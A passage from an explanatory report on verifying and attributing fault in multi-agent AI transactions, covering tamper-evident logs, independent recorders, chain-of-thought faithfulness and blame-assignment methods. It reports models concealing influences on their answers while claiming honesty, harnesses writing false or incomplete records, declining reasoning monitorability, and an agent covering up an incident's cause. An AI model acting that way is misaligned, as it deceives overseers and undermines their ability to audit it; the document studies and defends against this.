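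Different disputes call for different parts of the bundle. The table applies Alshammari and Bahsi's distinctions to the bearings order.

| Question | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the manufacturer's sub-agent write the order? | Its signature, and proof that the log contains this exact message | Whether the distributor received it |
| Did the distributor receive it? | A receipt signed by the distributor | Whether anyone read it or shipped the goods |
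| Did the sub-agent have authority to place it? | The signed delegation chain and any earlier steps the policy requires | Whether the distributor received or completed the order |

In the prototype, a receipt means that the receiving organisation has checked the message and admitted it for processing under a named version of its policy. A log entry or a successful network transmission doesn't prove this. In ten tests, the software refused a request after logging the message, so an arbitrator who relied on the log alone would have wrongly concluded that the receiver had accepted the request.

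The verifier accepts or rejects a bundle under a policy that lists the required checks. When the policy omitted the delegation check, the verifier, as designed, accepted ten bundles whose delegation chains came from other messages. "Accepted" therefore means little unless the companies agreed on the policy beforehand. The delegation check is also crude, because it requires every value in a delegation to match its parent exactly. It would probably reject the sub-agent's £9,000 limit because the purchasing agent's was £10,000.

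Alshammari and Bahsi tested the prototype on 300 synthetic medical cases. In each, a doctor's agent referred a patient, a consultant's agent ordered a scan, a laboratory's agent returned the result and another agent submitted an insurance claim. Checking a claim took a median of 930 milliseconds, and the median bundle was 4.6 to 6.9 kilobytes, depending on the message type.

Much of the delay came from how the verifier confirmed that a signed root belonged to the witness's history. It read all 1,200 records in the history twice and checked two signatures on each. Without this step, the median delay fell to 352 milliseconds. Even the longer delay hardly matters in a dispute, but the step takes longer as the history grows.

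The verifier rejected all 17 bundles that the researchers deliberately corrupted or misused. But in 100 trials, an early version accepted a claim after the researchers replaced its cited scan result with another valid result from the same case and examination. In the bearings dispute, this would be like supporting an invoice with a real approval for a different order. The researchers then made each claim include a signed reference to the exact earlier message and its place in the log, and the corrected verifier rejected all 200 substitutions.

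The experiment doesn't show that a witness would catch a dishonest operator. The log and the witness had separate keys, but both ran under the same administration, and the prototype's witness signed roots without checking their consistency. Old bundles remain useful only if someone keeps the old public keys and a record of when each was valid or revoked.

### What a blockchain adds

A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that no single company can rewrite it. Agent Flight Recorder uses one to hold the outside trace. The software groups entries into batches, computes a Merkle root Mₜ for each batch and links it to the previous batch with the formula Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁). It posts the 32-byte result, Rₜ, to the blockchain with a pointer to the previous one, while the entries stay with the company.

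Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the processing charge for 100 postings on a test network and used it to project the cost of anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100. The projected cost was $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a layer-2 network, which handles transactions more cheaply and settles them on Ethereum. Both figures assume fixed fees and an ether price of $2,500.

Smaller batches cost more but leave less time to rewrite entries before the next posting. At one entry per second, batches of ten leave ten seconds between postings and cost $22.95 on the layer-2 network, while batches of 1,000 leave about 17 minutes and cost 23 cents.

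The main advantage of posting hashes to a blockchain is that the parties don't have to agree in advance on who should hold the commitments. Even if the two agents had met online only an hour before the order, the distributor could check the manufacturer's log against the blockchain. It would need to know which blockchain account belonged to the manufacturer and to get the entries and proofs from someone. If the manufacturer lost them, the posted hash would show only that a log had existed.

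Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for companies that already agree on an auditor. They did not test their system against either.

In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the blockchain in their earlier design with hash chains. Blockchain transactions were slow, cost money and required all participants to share a ledger. Each agent now signs the hash chains with a key protected by the core of its computer's operating system. The paper reports no measurements, and the new design requires more trust in a machine that one side of the dispute probably runs. Companies with a standing supply agreement can name a log operator in the contract, so a blockchain seems most useful in open environments, where the parties have no such contract.

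### Recording an action before it takes effect

All these methods protect only entries that have been recorded. If the manufacturer's harness never logs an order, its hash chain remains valid and its roots still match. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals because an action that bypasses their recorder leaves no trace in it.

References between messages can reveal some of the gaps. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system in which each message cites the hashes of the messages it responds to, and the record includes delivery receipts. If the sub-agent's order cites an approval that nobody can produce, the auditor knows that something is missing. The references don't reveal influence outside the recorded channel, such as an unlogged change to the stock-planning board.

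A stricter approach is completeness by construction, in which no action takes effect until the log has committed an entry for it. The manufacturer would put a gateway between its agents and the outside world, and give only the gateway the credentials for placing orders. When the sub-agent asks to buy bearings, the gateway writes an entry, waits for the log to confirm it and then sends the order. If the log is down, the gateway holds the order until the log is working again and confirms the entry.

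An entry made before the agent acts can describe only the intended action, so the gateway has to add the result afterwards. If the system crashes in between, the log will show an attempt with no known outcome, and an investigator can ask the distributor what happened.

Alshammari and Bahsi's prototype also returns its output only after saving the evidence bundle. Microsoft's specification, by contrast, forbids audit logging from delaying a decision. When the queue of events awaiting export is full (1,024 events by default), the software discards the oldest. This lets agents keep working while the log is down, but it also means that a missing entry is not good evidence that nothing happened.

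Local checks can add little delay, judging by Aegis's median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. Waiting for another organisation's log would add network delay, and an outage there would stop the agent. A company could require its agents to wait for the log before placing orders or making payments, but not before looking up prices.

The rule also fails if the agent can act without going through the gateway. Remote attestation could give the distributor some assurance that it cannot. A protected part of the manufacturer's processor would take a hash of the gateway software as it loaded and sign it with a key kept in the hardware. The distributor could then compare that hash with the hash of a published version. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest this as future work. Attestation would make the gateway harder to bypass, but a stolen attestation key or a route outside the protected software could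 still defeat it.

### Entries that were false when written

A record can be complete, unaltered and validly signed, and still be false. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a gale when there is only a light breeze. Its log can be intact, and nobody will find the error without other evidence, such as a reading from a nearby station or a satellite image. Keita and Homan describe a deliberate case, in which a compromised operating system feeds false readings to the software that records them.

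False records have passed their own hash check in at least one test, so to confirm the buyer's approval, the arbitrator would need evidence produced outside the purchasing system, such as an approval signed with a key that only the buyer held.

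## Can a record be believed when the agent's own software wrote it?

In the bearings dispute, the manufacturer's harness both ran the purchasing agent and logged what it did. Hash chains and outside timestamps can show that nobody has edited the log since, but the arbitrator also needs to know whether the harness left anything out or made anything up. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether someone who wasn't there can tell.

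The study tested five harnesses for coding agents on fourteen tasks, each of which was to fix a software fault. Eight tasks recreated failures from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. Each harness attempted every task twice with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model and twice with DeepSeek V4 Pro, for 140 runs per model. Three of the harnesses also attempted every task twice with GPT-5.5, for another 84 runs. No run lasted more than seven minutes.

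Three language models and a panel of people then read the records and had to say what the agent did, what the fault was and whether anyone had altered the record. The models also had to quote the passages that supported each answer, and a mechanical rule labelled every passage by its author. Some passages were the agent's own words, and others were tool output recorded by the harness. The researchers supplied the only material from outside the harness, which was a failed test result from before the run and a list of the final code changes.

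### Gaps that don't show

Dai and colleagues also audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They looked for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent, and found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but it was written by the same software that ran the agent. The other thirteen kept no such log.

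A language model read the source code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that qualified. Nobody repeated this part of the audit by hand, and it excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

The researchers tested what a hash chain would add by giving one to a harness called aider and making aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a paragraph in which the agent appeared to report that every test had passed. All 28 hash chains passed verification, because each one covered exactly what the harness had written.

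Records can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. In the GPT-5.5 runs, 19 of the 28 records from SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, omitted tool calls that the model had made, and 37 of 412 calls were missing in total. SWE-agent accepts one call per turn, so when the model sent several together, the harness rejected them and logged neither the calls nor the rejection. It did the same when a call contained a setting it didn't accept. These two causes explain 35 of the missing calls.

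The refused calls never ran, so the records still showed what the agent had done, but not everything it had tried to do.

Dai and colleagues found misleading gaps or labels in only 33 of the 365 records they had not altered, and SWE-agent had written nearly all of those 33. But the faulty records looked as complete and orderly as the rest, so an arbitrator with a single record could not tell whether it was faulty.

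Commercial audit logs have had gaps too. In July 2025, a researcher at a security company found that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file without recording this in the customer's audit log. Microsoft rated the problem "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. The OECD's incident database entry, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), confirms the fix and lists no direct harm. Microsoft told Pistachio that it had no plans to disclose the gap, so customers may still hold incomplete logs from before the fix without knowing it.

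Fixes to logging software may not last. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log four types of administrative change in September 2025. Microsoft had fixed all four by early October. In later tests, the tool again missed two of them some of the time, and Microsoft's engineers said in March 2026 that they could not reproduce the problem.

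In both cases, the people who found the gap could check the log against what they knew they had just done, but a customer with only the log would have had nothing to check it against.

### What readers can tell from a record

The records were useful for working out what had gone wrong. The table shows how the readers did on the runs that used Claude Sonnet 5. A passage counts as supported if it contains anything beyond the agent's own words, even tool output that the harness itself filed.

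| Reader | Named the fault | Quoted passages with support | Reader's own estimate of that share | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 87% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48% | 94% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 41% | 96% | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 tasks | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

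When given only the final code, no model named the fault in more than 17% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 might have benefited from having also driven the agents whose records it was reading, but it still named the fault in 83% of the DeepSeek runs and 88% of the GPT-5.5 runs.

The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. They overestimated the share of supported passages by 18 to 55 percentage points. Between 4% and 15% of the passages they quoted, depending on the model, did not appear in the material. If an arbitrator asked one of these models to assess the manufacturer's log, the model might well name the right fault but describe the agent's unsupported statements as corroborated.

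To test whether readers could detect altered records, Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and removed, changed or added one entry in each copy. They refined the alterations until a model that saw the original and the copy side by side could pick the altered one little better than chance. The readers saw only one version at a time. Claude Sonnet 5 noticed about half of the alterations and raised few false alarms. Gemini flagged more of them, but it also flagged two in five of the untouched records, so its warnings were weak evidence of alteration.

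Missing entries were especially hard to spot. The researchers showed two of the models the false aider records, mixed with honest ones, and asked outright whether each was a faithful account. Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged the honest records more often than the incomplete ones.

The invented paragraph about passing tests was easier to catch, and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged it in all 14 records. But when the researchers asked the same model only what happened in the run, it quoted the paragraph as the agent's own report every time. An investigator who asks only for a summary may therefore get the false statement without a warning.

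### Adding a second writer

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a recorder that runs outside the harness. A harness can write anything in its own log, but it still has to call the model and act on other systems, so the recorder monitors both points. It logs every request and reply between the harness and the model. Where the harness acts on other systems, it logs each program that starts and each file that changes. The recorder keeps its entries in a hash-chained log that the harness cannot write to, and a public service timestamps the latest entry.

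A program then compares the two accounts. If the second writer logged a message that is missing from the harness's record, the harness left it out. If the harness's record contains a message that the second writer did not log, the harness invented or changed it. The table applies this comparison to three hypothetical events in the bearings order.

| Event | Harness's record | Second writer's log | What the comparison reports |
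|---|---|---|---|
| The model asks to buy £12,000 worth of bearings, and the harness refuses | No entry | The request | The record omits a request |
| The model asks to order 4,000 bearings for £8,400 | The request | The same request | No discrepancy |
| The harness invents a message in which the model says it checked the price with procurement | The invented message | No entry | The record contains a message the model never sent |

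The comparison matches text by fixed rules rather than a reader's judgement. This seems to matter, because model readers were no better at naming the fault when they were simply given the second log along with the record.

In the most demanding test of the method, Dai and colleagues fixed all the rules before the GPT-5.5 runs began. The program found 64 of 66 alterations. It reported no invented or changed entries in the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing entries in 15 of them, but these were the tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. To check that the rules weren't too lax, the researchers also compared 199 unaltered records with the second writer's log from a different task, and the program reported discrepancies in every one.

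The comparison rules need some adjustment for each harness. In an earlier test on the DeepSeek runs, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 untouched originals. Most of these false alarms happened because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the second writer has no copy of it. After the researchers added exemptions for this and a few similar cases, only one false alarm remained. A company that changed its harness's log format would probably have to recheck its exemptions.

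The method takes few resources to run. The recorder between the harness and the model added about a millisecond to each call. The second writer's log has to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the harness's record, but the prototype stored 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step.

### What a second writer can't settle

The second writer protects against false records from the harness, whether accidental or deliberate, but only if its operator is honest. If the manufacturer ran both the harness and the second writer, it could alter both accounts so that they matched.

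Dai and colleagues found a partial answer by comparing the second writer's log with copies kept by the model's provider, which an operator could not have changed. The provider returned copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and each matched the log byte for byte. When they later tested two more harnesses, however, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would have no outside provider to supply copies.

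The provider's copies also cover only what went to and from the model. They could show that the sub-agent asked to order bearings, but not that an order reached the distributor. The distributor's own log is the best independent record of that, and signed receipts like those in PeerReview would link it to the manufacturer's log.

A harness can also give the model false information, in which case both accounts of the model's messages will contain the same falsehood. Dai and colleagues tested this with a harness that reported failed software tests as passed, both to the model and in its record. The second writer exposed the false report in all 11 runs where it occurred, because it had separately logged that the test program ended in failure. It raised no alarm in 14 honest runs. But it logged only whether the program succeeded, not what it printed, so it could miss a subtler falsehood.

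The most serious gap for the bearings dispute is that the comparison doesn't check the prompts a harness writes, because the second writer has no independent account of where they came from. The buyer's approval would probably reach the purchasing agent as a prompt. The second writer could then confirm that the model received the words "Approved, up to £10,000", but not that the buyer had sent them.

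In adversarial tests, the original rules missed some fabricated entries, and a revised version caught every attempt in the following round.

The evidence also covers a narrow range of work. All five harnesses ran coding agents on short tasks under a single operator, and no task involved a purchase or a second company. Comparing two accounts should also work for other kinds of tasks, but the detection rates may not carry over. A purchasing agent may work for days and act mostly through other companies' systems, where the manufacturer's second writer would record only the messages to and from those systems.

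### Is written reasoning evidence of why an agent acted?

Suppose both accounts agree that the sub-agent wrote "The buyer has approved this, so I will place the order" just before it ordered the bearings. That establishes that the model wrote the sentence, but not that the approval was the reason for the order. Researchers call a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer.

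An agent usually does what it has just said it will do. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which language models played poker and stated each decision on a labelled line before acting. The action contradicted the stated decision in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases, depending on the model. When Wang's software instead extracted the decision from ordinary prose, it reported contradictions in 22% to 26% of cases for two of the models, mostly because the prose mentioned several options and the software picked the wrong one. Companies could avoid this by having their agents log each decision in a fixed field.

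The link between the reasoning and the decision was weaker. In one poker hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning at 42% when it needed only 16.7% to break even. It restated a rule under which it should have raised, but then only called. Misapplied rules like this made up about a third of the model's classifiable errors, and nearly all of these misapplications erred toward caution. An auditor who read only the rule and the estimate would have predicted the wrong action.

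A model's reasoning can also omit something that influenced its answer. Researchers often test for this by planting a hint to a wrong answer in a question and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models often used such hints without saying so. Emmons and colleagues found the same year that Gemini models used hints without saying so much less often when following the hint required a calculation, because they generally wrote the calculation out.

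*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) repeated that experiment on eleven models from six families. All eleven followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, and much of this went unmentioned. With harder hints, concealed use fell close to chance for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints but almost always said so.

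Written reasoning is therefore better evidence when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. A model can probably compare a price of £8,400 with a limit of £9,000 without writing out its reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues also caution that the models often explained their reasoning when they didn't need to, and that this habit might disappear if developers trained models in ways that rewarded hiding it.

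Newer models often ignore planted hints, so Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, looked for influences that come from a model's own preferences. In one test, they asked the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to choose the best of four answers to each question in a file. A single model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them to different models. Both agents favoured answers labelled as the work of more capable models. In 1,000 runs, neither agent told the user that the labels had influenced its choices. The researchers didn't examine the agents' private reasoning in this test.

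In one test, models had to estimate a quantity, and a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Claude models often wrote that they were ignoring the donation and giving an honest figure, while adjusting the estimate until it landed on the side that triggered the donation. Qwen models showed a similar bias but often said they were aiming for the donation.

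A purchasing agent might favour a well-known distributor in the same way, and the record of one order would not show it. Betley and colleagues could detect the bias only by running the same task many times with one detail changed, and they still could not tell which individual answers it had affected. An arbitrator who suspected favouritism would need to rerun the purchasing agent with the distributors' names swapped, which is possible only if the manufacturer has kept the agent's exact instructions, tools and model version.

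The "reasoning" a company can log may not be the model's own text, because providers of closed models often release only a summary of it. Betley and colleagues compared the summaries with the full reasoning for Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the summaries sometimes said a donation had influenced the model's estimate when the full reasoning did not say so. The summaries were closer to the truth in that test, but an arbitrator could still quote an explanation that the agent never gave.

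Reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that the model is harder to oversee by reading its reasoning. The model can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, although its reasoning remains legible.

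Outsiders have trouble checking such reports because developers restrict access to the full reasoning, partly to stop competitors from training on it. For the bearings order, the arbitrator could treat the sub-agent's sentence about the buyer's approval as a lead and look for the approval itself.

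## Can the record show which agent or company caused a failure?

Suppose the two companies accept each other's records, but the bearings arrive with a 25 mm bore when the buyer had approved 20 mm. The manufacturer's sub-agent copied the wrong part number from the quote into the order. Under the supply agreement, the distributor's sales agent must compare each order with the buyer's approval, but it skipped this check. The distributor must pay for returns when that happens.

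Asking who caused the failure could mean asking which step went wrong first, what would have prevented the harm, or who is answerable for the cost. The first error was the sub-agent's copying error, which happened inside the manufacturer. Either a correct part number or a completed check would have prevented the harm. The distributor is answerable for the cost because the agreement says so. Under a different returns clause, the manufacturer would have to pay, even though the record would be the same.

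### How often models find the faulty step

Most of the research is about finding the faulty step. In failure attribution, a language model reads the record of a failed run to identify the agent responsible and the decisive step, roughly the point where failure became unavoidable.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues defined the task of identifying which agent caused a failure, and at which step. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, with the responsible agent and step in each marked by people. The records include what the agents wrote, but not the prompts and data they were working from. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers cannot reliably find the fault from such a record in at least 21% of the runs.

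Labelling runs by hand is slow. *AgenTracer*, also from 2025, describes software that produces labels by planting faults in runs and by replaying failed runs with changes. The researchers trained a small model on more than 2,000 of these examples. On Who&When, it beat much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18%.

Chen and colleagues instead improved the record by keeping each agent's full input, configuration and tool logs for 220 failed runs collected from three agent systems. In one test, the judging model could also rerun the system from a step suspected of causing the failure.

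Newer models do better even with the older records. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 126 of the Who&When runs. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 45.2%, compared with 11.9% for random guessing. The researchers tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 separately, and the two models scored between 45.2% and 50.0% over repeated attempts. *BLADE* (2026) reports the highest average in the table, over five sets of failed runs.

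| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best methods in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| 220 runs, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| 220 runs, full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| 220 runs, full record and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 126 Who&When runs, GPT-5.5 | Not measured | 45.2% |
| Five sets of runs, October 2026 | 66.8% | 57.6% |

The rows use different runs and methods, so only the three for the 220 runs can be compared fairly. Those three suggest that companies should log what their agents received as well as what the agents wrote. The judge in those rows was given the correct answer to the task. With the full record, its accuracy at naming the step fell from 30.3% to 26.1% when the answer was withheld.

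Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step, partly because a run has only a few agents and many steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an older model, named the right agent in 60% of one group of Who&When runs but the right step in only 7%. It often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason, which would be little use to an arbitrator who has to give reasons. Neither Who&When nor the collection by Chen and colleagues contains runs in which agents from separate companies dealt with each other, so scores on them don't show how often a model would name the right company.

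### Is there one right answer?

Experts often disagree about which steps in an agent run were at fault. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark the faulty steps in 289 runs, and the experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who expected the agents to start with a web search blamed a different step from an analyst who thought it reasonable to start by writing code. When the researchers sampled a model several times, its answers included many of the experts' different answers. They conclude that earlier benchmarks underrated models by accepting only one answer.

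The labelling rule can even change which company is at fault. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, if a later agent is responsible for catching a mistake and fails to, that failure is the decisive step. In the bearings case, the decisive step would be the distributor's skipped check, not the manufacturer's copying error.

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failed runs by a customer-service agent. Replay found an action that made success impossible in only 66 of them. In the rest, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, and the failure label marked the point where it gave up. In three groups of such runs, a rule that always picked the last step, without reading the text, was right in 67% to 96% of cases. The share of failures with a decisive step varies widely,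 however. In a telecoms test with GPT-4.1, replay could confirm a decisive step in 87% of failures.

Researchers who plant a fault in a run know the correct answer, but planting it can leave other clues. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting a fault. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in one of the dataset's agent systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the fault. Models they trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when plausible reasoning was added after the fault. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which had no such training, had scored only 56% to 59%, but inserted text lowered their scores by at most 9 points.

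An arbitrator could use a model like these to choose which entries to examine first. The model's answer alone would be a poor basis for making a company pay, especially since models also overstate the strength of their evidence.

### How Audita grades responsibility

Du and Chen's Audita, in which each message cites the messages it responds to, also addresses which changes would have prevented the harm. The citations form a graph that crosses company boundaries. In the bearings case it would run from the buyer's approval through the delegation and the order to the distributor's acceptance. Each author also signs a statement of the effect the message should have. After an incident, the analysis goes as follows:

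1. The operator defines the harm as a condition that software can check, such as "the shipped part differs from the approved part". Audita follows the citations back from there and collects the verified messages that led to it.
2. It drops every message whose intended effect never contributed to the harm. An earlier wrong order that the distributor's system had rejected would drop out here.
3. It looks for the smallest sets of messages or omissions that would have prevented the harm if they had been different, and grades them.
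4. It reruns the agents with each change. If the risk of harm doesn't fall by a set margin, Audita doesn't report that cause.
5. It compares each participant's conduct with a list of registered duties. A participant is culpable only if it was a cause and also breached a duty.

The grade for each set of causes is:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

X is the set of messages or omissions that must change, and W is the set that the analysis must hold fixed for the change to make a difference. The vertical bars denote the number of items in each set. A participant's responsibility is the highest grade of any set that includes one of its messages or omissions.

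In the bearings case, correcting the order alone would have prevented the harm, so X has one member, W is empty and the manufacturer's grade is 1. Completing the check alone would also have prevented it, so the distributor's grade is 1 too. If two of the manufacturer's agents had each sent an order that was enough to cause the harm, changing only one order would not have prevented it, so X would contain both and each agent's grade would be ½.

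Du and Chen intend these grades as an input to human and legal judgment. The grades are not shares of the blame and need not add up to one, so the companies could not use them to split the cost of the return.

### The guarantee against false accusation

A dishonest participant can make an innocent one a cause of the failure. The distributor could program its agent to ship the wrong part whenever the manufacturer's order cites a discount, and to behave properly otherwise. The manufacturer would have done nothing wrong, but a rerun without its order would correctly show that the harm would not have happened without it.

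Du and Chen prove that this trick cannot make the manufacturer culpable. If a participant's own verified messages comply with its registered duties, Audita never classes it as culpable, even if all the others conspire using valid keys. A related theorem covers how the innocent party became a cause. Each participant registers a standard policy in advance, and Audita can then produce a certificate that lists the participants whose departures from their policies created the situation.

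Du and Chen's guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- Audita can rerun the agents exactly, with fixed model weights and settings.
- Agents influence each other only through the recorded channel.
- Nobody steals a signing key.

Software must also be able to check the duties against a participant's own messages, its omissions and the inputs it received. An accusation from somebody else doesn't count as a breach.

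The first assumption would not hold for many companies, because they use provider-hosted models. Reruns then give statistical support rather than exact proof. The manufacturer and the distributor would also have to let each other, or a neutral party, rerun their agents.

This protection can leave nobody culpable for a harmful error. Suppose the distributor's agent had performed every duty but misread an ambiguous drawing. Du and Chen prove that when compliant agents can make honest mistakes, no such list of duties can both clear all compliant conduct and catch every wrong output that caused harm. The companies would therefore still need a rule about who pays when nobody is culpable.

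### Audita's test results

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of language models that solved mathematics problems. Three solvers worked in parallel, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier reviewed the result. Du and Chen measured error as the total difference between the reported and the true responsibility grades. Audita's error was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. However, the true grades came from the same theory of causation and duty that Audita uses, so the test partly measures Audita's agreement with its own definitions.

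Under that theory, naming a single culprit was nearly always wrong, because in 95% to 98% of the incidents the causes included both a solver's error and the aggregator's failure to perform a duty that would have prevented the harm.

Further tests used a simulated robot facility. In 300 accidents with no culprit, Audita assigned blame to nobody, whereas the language-model judges named someone every time, even though their instructions allowed "NONE" as an answer. In 600 attacks by insiders with valid keys, the victim was always a cause, but Audita never marked it as culpable. When the researchers left 31% of the coordination unrecorded, Audita missed part of the responsibility but didn't overstate anyone's.

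Audita had no clear advantage over the judges on the Who&When records, which nobody can rerun. It named the right agent in 40.8% of runs, compared with 41% to 51% for the judges. Du and Chen have not tested Audita on physical robots or production systems.

### When the companies' records disagree

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on agents with separate principals. It covers more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, from legal work to contract negotiations. Each agent ran in its own sandbox with private documents and instructions, and could reach the others only by message. The researchers compared the agents' claims with logs of the agents' actions. They identified 20 kinds of failure in four groups, which concern finding and using other agents, keeping records consistent, checking claims, and conduct.

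Conflicting records are one of the 20 failures in the study. It doesn't report how often they occur, because it was designed only to identify which failures occur. In one run, an agent in charge of responding to a security incident had private instructions to cover up the cause. It filed a record that blamed a content-delivery network, while the forensics agent's record identified an abused access token. Both records passed validation. The agent in charge had withheld the entry that would have let the two sides reconcile the two records.

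A shared record may not be enough to show what caused a failure. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) warns that the cause may lie in a step that nobody observed, and may become visible only later. When more than one company is involved, that step may be in a log that one of them has not disclosed.

In a more ordinary case, a team was handling a sales opportunity. The coordinating agent marked the case as pending because four functions, including marketing, "did not issue records for this case". The coordinating agent had sent four messages during the run, none of them to the marketing agent.

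An investigator who read only the coordinator's note would blame marketing. A complete coordination history would show that nobody had asked marketing for anything, but not whether the coordinator was mistaken or lying. Shekkizhar and colleagues say outsiders cannot tell which without logs from the agent's own environment.

The false note might also spread. No agent in any of the runs went back to a source on its own initiative to check another agent's factual claim. If the distributor's agent repeated such a note in its own record, an arbitrator could mistake the copy for independent confirmation.

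### When every entry is correct

Suppose the manufacturer's agent orders 400 units, meaning boxes of ten, and the distributor's agent ships 400 single bearings. Each company's log is accurate by its own definition of "unit". The shortage comes from the difference between the definitions, so an investigator looking for a faulty entry would find none or pick one arbitrarily.

Timing can have a similar effect. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' legal scenarios, a lead agent could call on three specialists and asked two of them for help. The specialist with the key expert report was still waiting for a colleague's reply when the lead filed its memo, and the specialist's assessment never reached the lead. The specialist's decision to wait was reasonable, but the lead had already waited four times, and current systems give an agent no way to tell whether a reply is on its way or the agents are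 deadlocked. Larger teams filed early like this in a higher share of runs.

Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest preventing early filing by changing the protocol or the harness, and preventing conflicting records by changing the protocol. In one successful negotiation, an agent read every term back to the other before either filed. A read-back would also have exposed the confusion over boxes. If the supply agreement required one, Audita could grade its omission. Without that requirement, the companies that agreed on the interface are probably jointly responsible, which no agent's log will show.

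### Blaming the agent or a junior approver

A detailed record can also help an organisation shift blame from managers to the staff and agents below them. Suppose the manufacturer's buyer has to approve 200 purchases a day, and one is a bad order. The record contains the buyer's name, the time and the word "approved". It has no entry for the manager who set the workload and cancelled the second review in a meeting months earlier. The company could discipline the buyer, or announce that it has replaced the sub-agent, without changing the process.

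Audita could make this worse. If the buyer had a registered duty to check every part number and the manager had no registered duties, only the buyer could be culpable. Du and Chen found that changing the standard of duty but not the facts reversed culpability in 69.8% of cases. The choice of judge can matter too. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports that weaker models too often blamed the agent's failures on defects in the task, so a company could choose a judge whose bias suits it.

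What a company owes others need not depend on who inside it was at fault. If the supply agreement makes the manufacturer responsible for every order signed with its key, the manufacturer cannot avoid the distributor's claim by blaming the buyer or the sub-agent.

The record can also identify people who failed to act. In 74 simulated accidents, a robot struck a worker because nobody had issued the required order to halt. Every command that was issued complied with the rules, and Audita attributed the accidents only to the missing order. The language-model judges attributed them to an innocent participant in 67% to 100% of runs unless their instructions listed the silent supervisor as a possible cause.

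This works only if somebody has registered the supervisor's duty. The manufacturer would have to record who set the approval limits and the workload, and who decided that one check was enough, with a duty attached to each decision. The manufacturer has little reason to volunteer this information, so the distributor would have to ask for it when the two companies negotiate the supply agreement.

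## What can be shared when the companies must keep secrets from each other?

In the bearings case, the distributor can check the order against the sub-agent's £9,000 limit only if the manufacturer reveals the limit. But a distributor that knew the limit before quoting would have little reason to offer the bearings for £8,400. Much of what an outsider needs to see in a record is information that a company would want to hide from the other side of a negotiation.

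Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, worked through a hypothetical booking in which some of the companies are also competitors. They designed Talea, a system in which agents publish signed records of their offers and decisions and carry out tasks over A2A. The records travel over the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. They have built only the part that passes messages and tasks between agents, and it runs in a test environment with a single operator. The rules for committing money and rooms exist only as a written design.

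### Booking 300 rooms within one budget

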